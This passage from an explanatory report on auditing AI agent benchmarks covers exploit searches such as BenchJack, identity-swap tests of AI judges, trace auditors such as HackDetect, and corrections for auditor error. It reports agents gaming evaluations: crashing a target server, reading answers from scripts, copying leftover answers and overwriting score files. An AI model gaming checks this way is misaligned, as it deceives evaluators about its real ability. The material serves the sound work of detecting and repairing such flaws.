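The tester also needs the opposite control, a solution known to be correct. If it fails, the task or the grader is broken. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver to show that each task works. They also suggest looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents fail tasks that seem easy, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

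On the office benchmark, the known solutions pass all 200 tasks. The do-nothing agent passes 6 because the records in those tasks are already correct. The tester changes the grader so that, to pass those 6, an agent must also state that it found no errors.

### Searching for exploits

Baselines catch only the shortcuts that the tester thought of. BenchJack uses a coding agent to look for others, in three stages:

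1. Reconnaissance. The agent sets up the benchmark, finds the code that runs and scores it, and maps where a candidate's output reaches the grader.
2. Flaw scan. The agent looks for eight known classes of flaw and records the location and severity of each one. Pattern-matching programs help with simple cases, such as a grader that runs text as code, but the agent has to read the scoring logic itself.
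3. Exploit construction. The agent writes a program that passes as many tasks as possible without doing them, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, and keeps improving it.

The third stage makes the findings easy to verify because the benchmark's own score shows whether an exploit works, whereas an expert has to check a list of suspected flaws.

BenchJack can also help repair benchmarks. After each successful attack, a second coding agent patches the benchmark, and BenchJack attacks the new version. This repeats until BenchJack can't build a working exploit or the remaining flaws would require a redesign. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use. On WebArena and OSWorld, it fell to zero.

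Wang and colleagues picked these four because they were more securely designed and a first round of patches had already worked well on them. The result is therefore weak evidence about benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where patches failed because the agent and the grader share an environment. Both the attacker and the repairer ran on Claude Code, so a rate of zero means only that this attacker found nothing more, and a different attacker might find more. A patch can also block honest solutions, so the tester should rerun the known solutions after every round.

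In the office benchmark, the search finds two leaks. In 30 of the 160 program-graded tasks, the harness leaves the finished answer in a temporary folder. In all 160, the agent can write to the file that holds its score, and an exploit that changes this file passes every task. The tester now knows that a candidate could use these leaks, but still has to find out whether this candidate did.

### Swapping identities

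Neither checklist includes a test of whether a judge can recognize a candidate. The closest item, in Zhu and colleagues' checklist, is evidence that an AI judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people. A judge could meet that standard on average and still favor one source when two answers are close in quality.

An evaluation can be tested for leaks with a swap like the one that defines ballot privacy. The tester keeps the content of two answers fixed and exchanges everything else that might identify their sources, such as file names, layout and response times. The judge then compares the answers again. If the judge still prefers the same content, those cues probably didn't decide the verdict.

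Judges also change their verdicts for no clear reason, so the tester needs a control in which the judge sees the same pairs again without a swap. In the office benchmark, the judge changes its verdict on 2 of the 40 unaltered pairs and 12 of the 40 swapped ones. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference. The candidate's memos all use bold headings and the professionals' don't, so the tester puts every memo into the same layout and repeats the swap. This time the judge changes 3 verdicts.

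The swap can't detect cues in the content itself, such as a favorite phrase. To find those, the tester can ask judges to guess who wrote each answer and calculate a blinding index.

### Reading the traces

Only the logs of a candidate's run can show whether it used a leak. Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators review these logs with the help of AI tools. When they searched old logs, they found that agents had succeeded by cheating in 4.8% of those from an internal version of CVE-Bench. The agents had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

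Some evaluations produce too much text for people to read in full. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that some generate 100 million to a billion tokens, or chunks of text, per task. Simple programs can do part of the work, such as one in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) that finds every "command not found" error by matching text. Recognizing a shortcut usually takes more judgment than matching text.

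Shao and colleagues' program, HackDetect, breaks that judgment into parts. It starts from a saved record of the task and its rules, the trace, the submitted work and the score. It works out what the agent was supposed to see, then picks out any events that might matter, preferring to include too many. An AI judge examines each event. It can open the saved files but can't change them or run commands. To report a misleading score, the judge needs evidence that a leak was available (Expose), that the agent used it (Exploit) and that the grader gave credit for the affected work (Mislead). A fault that lies entirely in the grader is an exception because it requires no action by the agent. Another program then checks that every event, file and line the judge cited exists.

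On 53 traces that people had labeled, 94% of HackDetect's findings were right (its precision), and it found 76% of the real cases (its recall). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 79% to 98% for precision and 61% to 87% for recall. HackDetect also matched all 21 human labels on a second benchmark.

Mohl and colleagues got much weaker results with simpler "scanners", which are prompts that tell a model to look for one kind of fault. The last column of this table gives precision divided by recall, which the next part uses:

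| Auditor, looking for leaked or copied answers | Precision | Recall | Precision ÷ recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackDetect | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.23 |
| Scanner using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 1.48 |
| Scanner using GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Either scanner | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

These figures come from different traces, so they don't prove that HackDetect is the better method. The scanners had to work on several unfamiliar benchmarks, and they flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench, where looking for hidden information is part of the task. They also caught real shortcuts, including one on a CORE-Bench task that required agents to rerun a paper's code and report a label from the resulting graph. An agent read the label in the plotting script instead.

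Comparing several traces makes shortcuts easier to detect. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 AI-written coding traces that engineers had checked. Slightly more than half contain a shortcut. The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 45% on single traces and 63% when it saw several together. The paper sometimes wrongly describes the 63% as the share of shortcuts detected. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single traces but missed a great many shortcuts. Detectors often excused a shortcut because the user in the trace had accepted the result.

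Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added little. In difficult cases, two AI judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but on a small set of deliberately difficult runs, people agreed with the judges' shared verdict in only 18 of 23 cases.

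Wang and colleagues see such errors as a reason to look for exploits before any agent runs. That makes sense, but the two methods find different things, since a trace can't reveal a grading fault that leaves no mark in it and an exploit search can't show what an agent did. *Log analysis* also answers the objection that AI auditors are as fallible as the agents they audit, arguing that looking for one behavior in a finished record is much easier than carrying out the task. This is probably true, but TRACE shows that testers still can't take an auditor's accuracy for granted. They should check it against traces from their own benchmark that people have labeled.

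### Correcting the count

An auditor's count is usually wrong in two ways, because some findings are false alarms and some real cases are missing. If the tester knows the auditor's precision and recall, the correction is:

Estimated cases = cases flagged × precision / recall

HackDetect flagged 331 of the 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, or 67%. Multiplying by 1.23 to correct the count gives about 406, or 82%. The GPT-5.4 scanner's multiplier is 0.56, so its raw count is almost twice the true number. Raw rates from different auditors therefore aren't comparable.

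The correction is only as reliable as the accuracy figures it uses. If HackDetect's recall were 0.87, the top of its confidence interval, the estimate would be about 356 runs. If recall were 0.61, the bottom of the interval, the estimate would exceed the 494 runs that exist.

Precision also depends on how common shortcuts are. Most of the labeled traces contained a copied solution, and HackDetect wrongly flagged 2 of the 15 that didn't. With the same error rates on 1,000 runs, 50 of which used a shortcut, it would catch about 38 of the 50 and raise about 127 false alarms, so its precision would be 23% instead of 94%. But error rates measured on one benchmark may not apply to another. HackDetect flagged none of the 820 runs in the five sets of tasks where it found no shortcuts, so its false-alarm rate there was far lower.

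For the office benchmark, the tester measures the AI auditor's accuracy directly. The auditor reads the 110 program-graded passes and flags 20. People check all 20 and confirm that 18 copied the leftover answer, so precision is 0.90. They also read a random half of the 90 unflagged traces and find 3 more cases, which suggests about 6 in all 90. Recall is then 18 out of 24, or 0.75, and the formula gives 20 × 0.90 / 0.75 = 24 cases. If the people made no mistakes, the true number is probably between 21 and 31. They see no agent writing to its own score file in the traces they read.

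### When the audit finds nothing

If testers read randomly chosen traces and find no use of a leak, they can put an upper limit on how often the candidate used one, though no audit can prove that a test has no leaks. If a share p of runs use a leak, the chance that n random traces contain no such run is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so finding none in n traces gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. The bound is about 5% for 60 traces and 1% for 300.

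The rule assumes that the reader recognizes every case. If the reader catches only a fraction r of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × r). Consistent with this formula, Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a rate of 5% takes about 75 traces if people read them and catch 80% of cases, or 120 if a scanner reads them and catches half.

The bound applies only to how often this candidate used a leak in this harness. It holds only if the traces are a random sample of the runs in question, because a search through runs chosen for other reasons is weak evidence about the rest.

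### Removing the leaks and rerunning

Once the tester has found the leaks, they can rerun the candidate without them. The drop in score is the score inflation gap. When several leaks affect the same task, it is safer to close them all, then reopen one at a time to see how much each adds to the score. Closing them one at a time can be misleading, because the candidate may switch to another leak and still pass.

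In the office benchmark, the tester deletes the leftover answers, locks the score file, and uses the corrected grader and the single memo layout. The candidate now passes 118 tasks, or 59%, so the gap is 6 points. If the tester had instead marked the 24 copied answers as failures, the score would have dropped by 12 points, to 53%. The candidate could evidently have solved many of those tasks without copying.

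Chance also affects the comparison. Between the two runs, 17 tasks changed from pass to fail and 5 from fail to pass, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1.5 to 10.5 points. Repeating both versions several times would narrow the interval.

Locking down a test to fix a leak can make it less realistic, since office workers have internet access. A tester can limit this problem by blocking only the leak or by providing saved copies of useful pages such as manuals. If using the open internet is part of the job, the tester can report scores with and without access and state which claim each score supports.

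An open test can also mismeasure ability. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld. The broken tasks understated one leading agent's performance by 28 percentage points.

### What a published score should disclose

Shao and colleagues want benchmark reports to state which resources were visible and which were withheld, and to include the traces, checks on the submitted work, the extent of the audit, and any measured inflation. Zhu and colleagues also ask for statistical uncertainty, baselines and known flaws. None of the ten benchmarks they examined met all their reporting criteria, and eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

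The office benchmark's report could fit in a short table. Before publishing, the tester reads a random 60 of the 118 passes from the rerun and finds no shortcuts:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can work out answers from company records and write professional memos |
| Conditions | Command line, no internet, one attempt per task |
| Score | 59% after repairs, 65% before |
| Skill-free baseline | A do-nothing agent scored 3% before repairs and 0% after |
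| Exploit search | One exploit passed all 160 program-graded tasks before repairs, and a new search found none after |
| Blinding | Swapping identities changed 3 of 40 verdicts after repairs, compared with 12 before |
| Traces | No shortcuts in 60 of 118 passes, so at most about 6% of passes used one |
| Limits | One candidate tested; the 6% assumes that readers catch 80% of cases |

The 6% comes from 3/(60 × 0.8) and corresponds to about 7 passes. Even if the candidate would have failed all of those tasks without a shortcut, its score would fall by only 3.5 points. A 10-point lead over another audited model is therefore unlikely to come from shortcuts alone, but a 2-point lead could.

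*Log analysis* argues that developers should release their traces by default, since otherwise the public has to accept scores without evidence. When traces contain private data, trade secrets or answers to secret questions, the paper suggests removing the sensitive parts or giving access only to independent evaluators. Hamin and Edelman add that benchmark makers should publish standard rules on which tools agents may use, which would make scores from different testers easier to compare.

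### When to audit again

Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to the tasks, agent, harness or grader. A stronger agent warrants a new audit even if the test is the same. The 6% bound for the office benchmark, for example, applies only to the candidate whose traces people read.

Earlier audits are still useful. A closed leak stays closed if nobody changes the set-up, and testers can save each exploit and run it again after every update, along with the do-nothing agent and the known solutions. Programmers routinely do the same with old bugs. These checks take little work, so testers can spend most of their effort on new traces. They should also keep the old traces, because a better auditor may find shortcuts in them that the first one missed.
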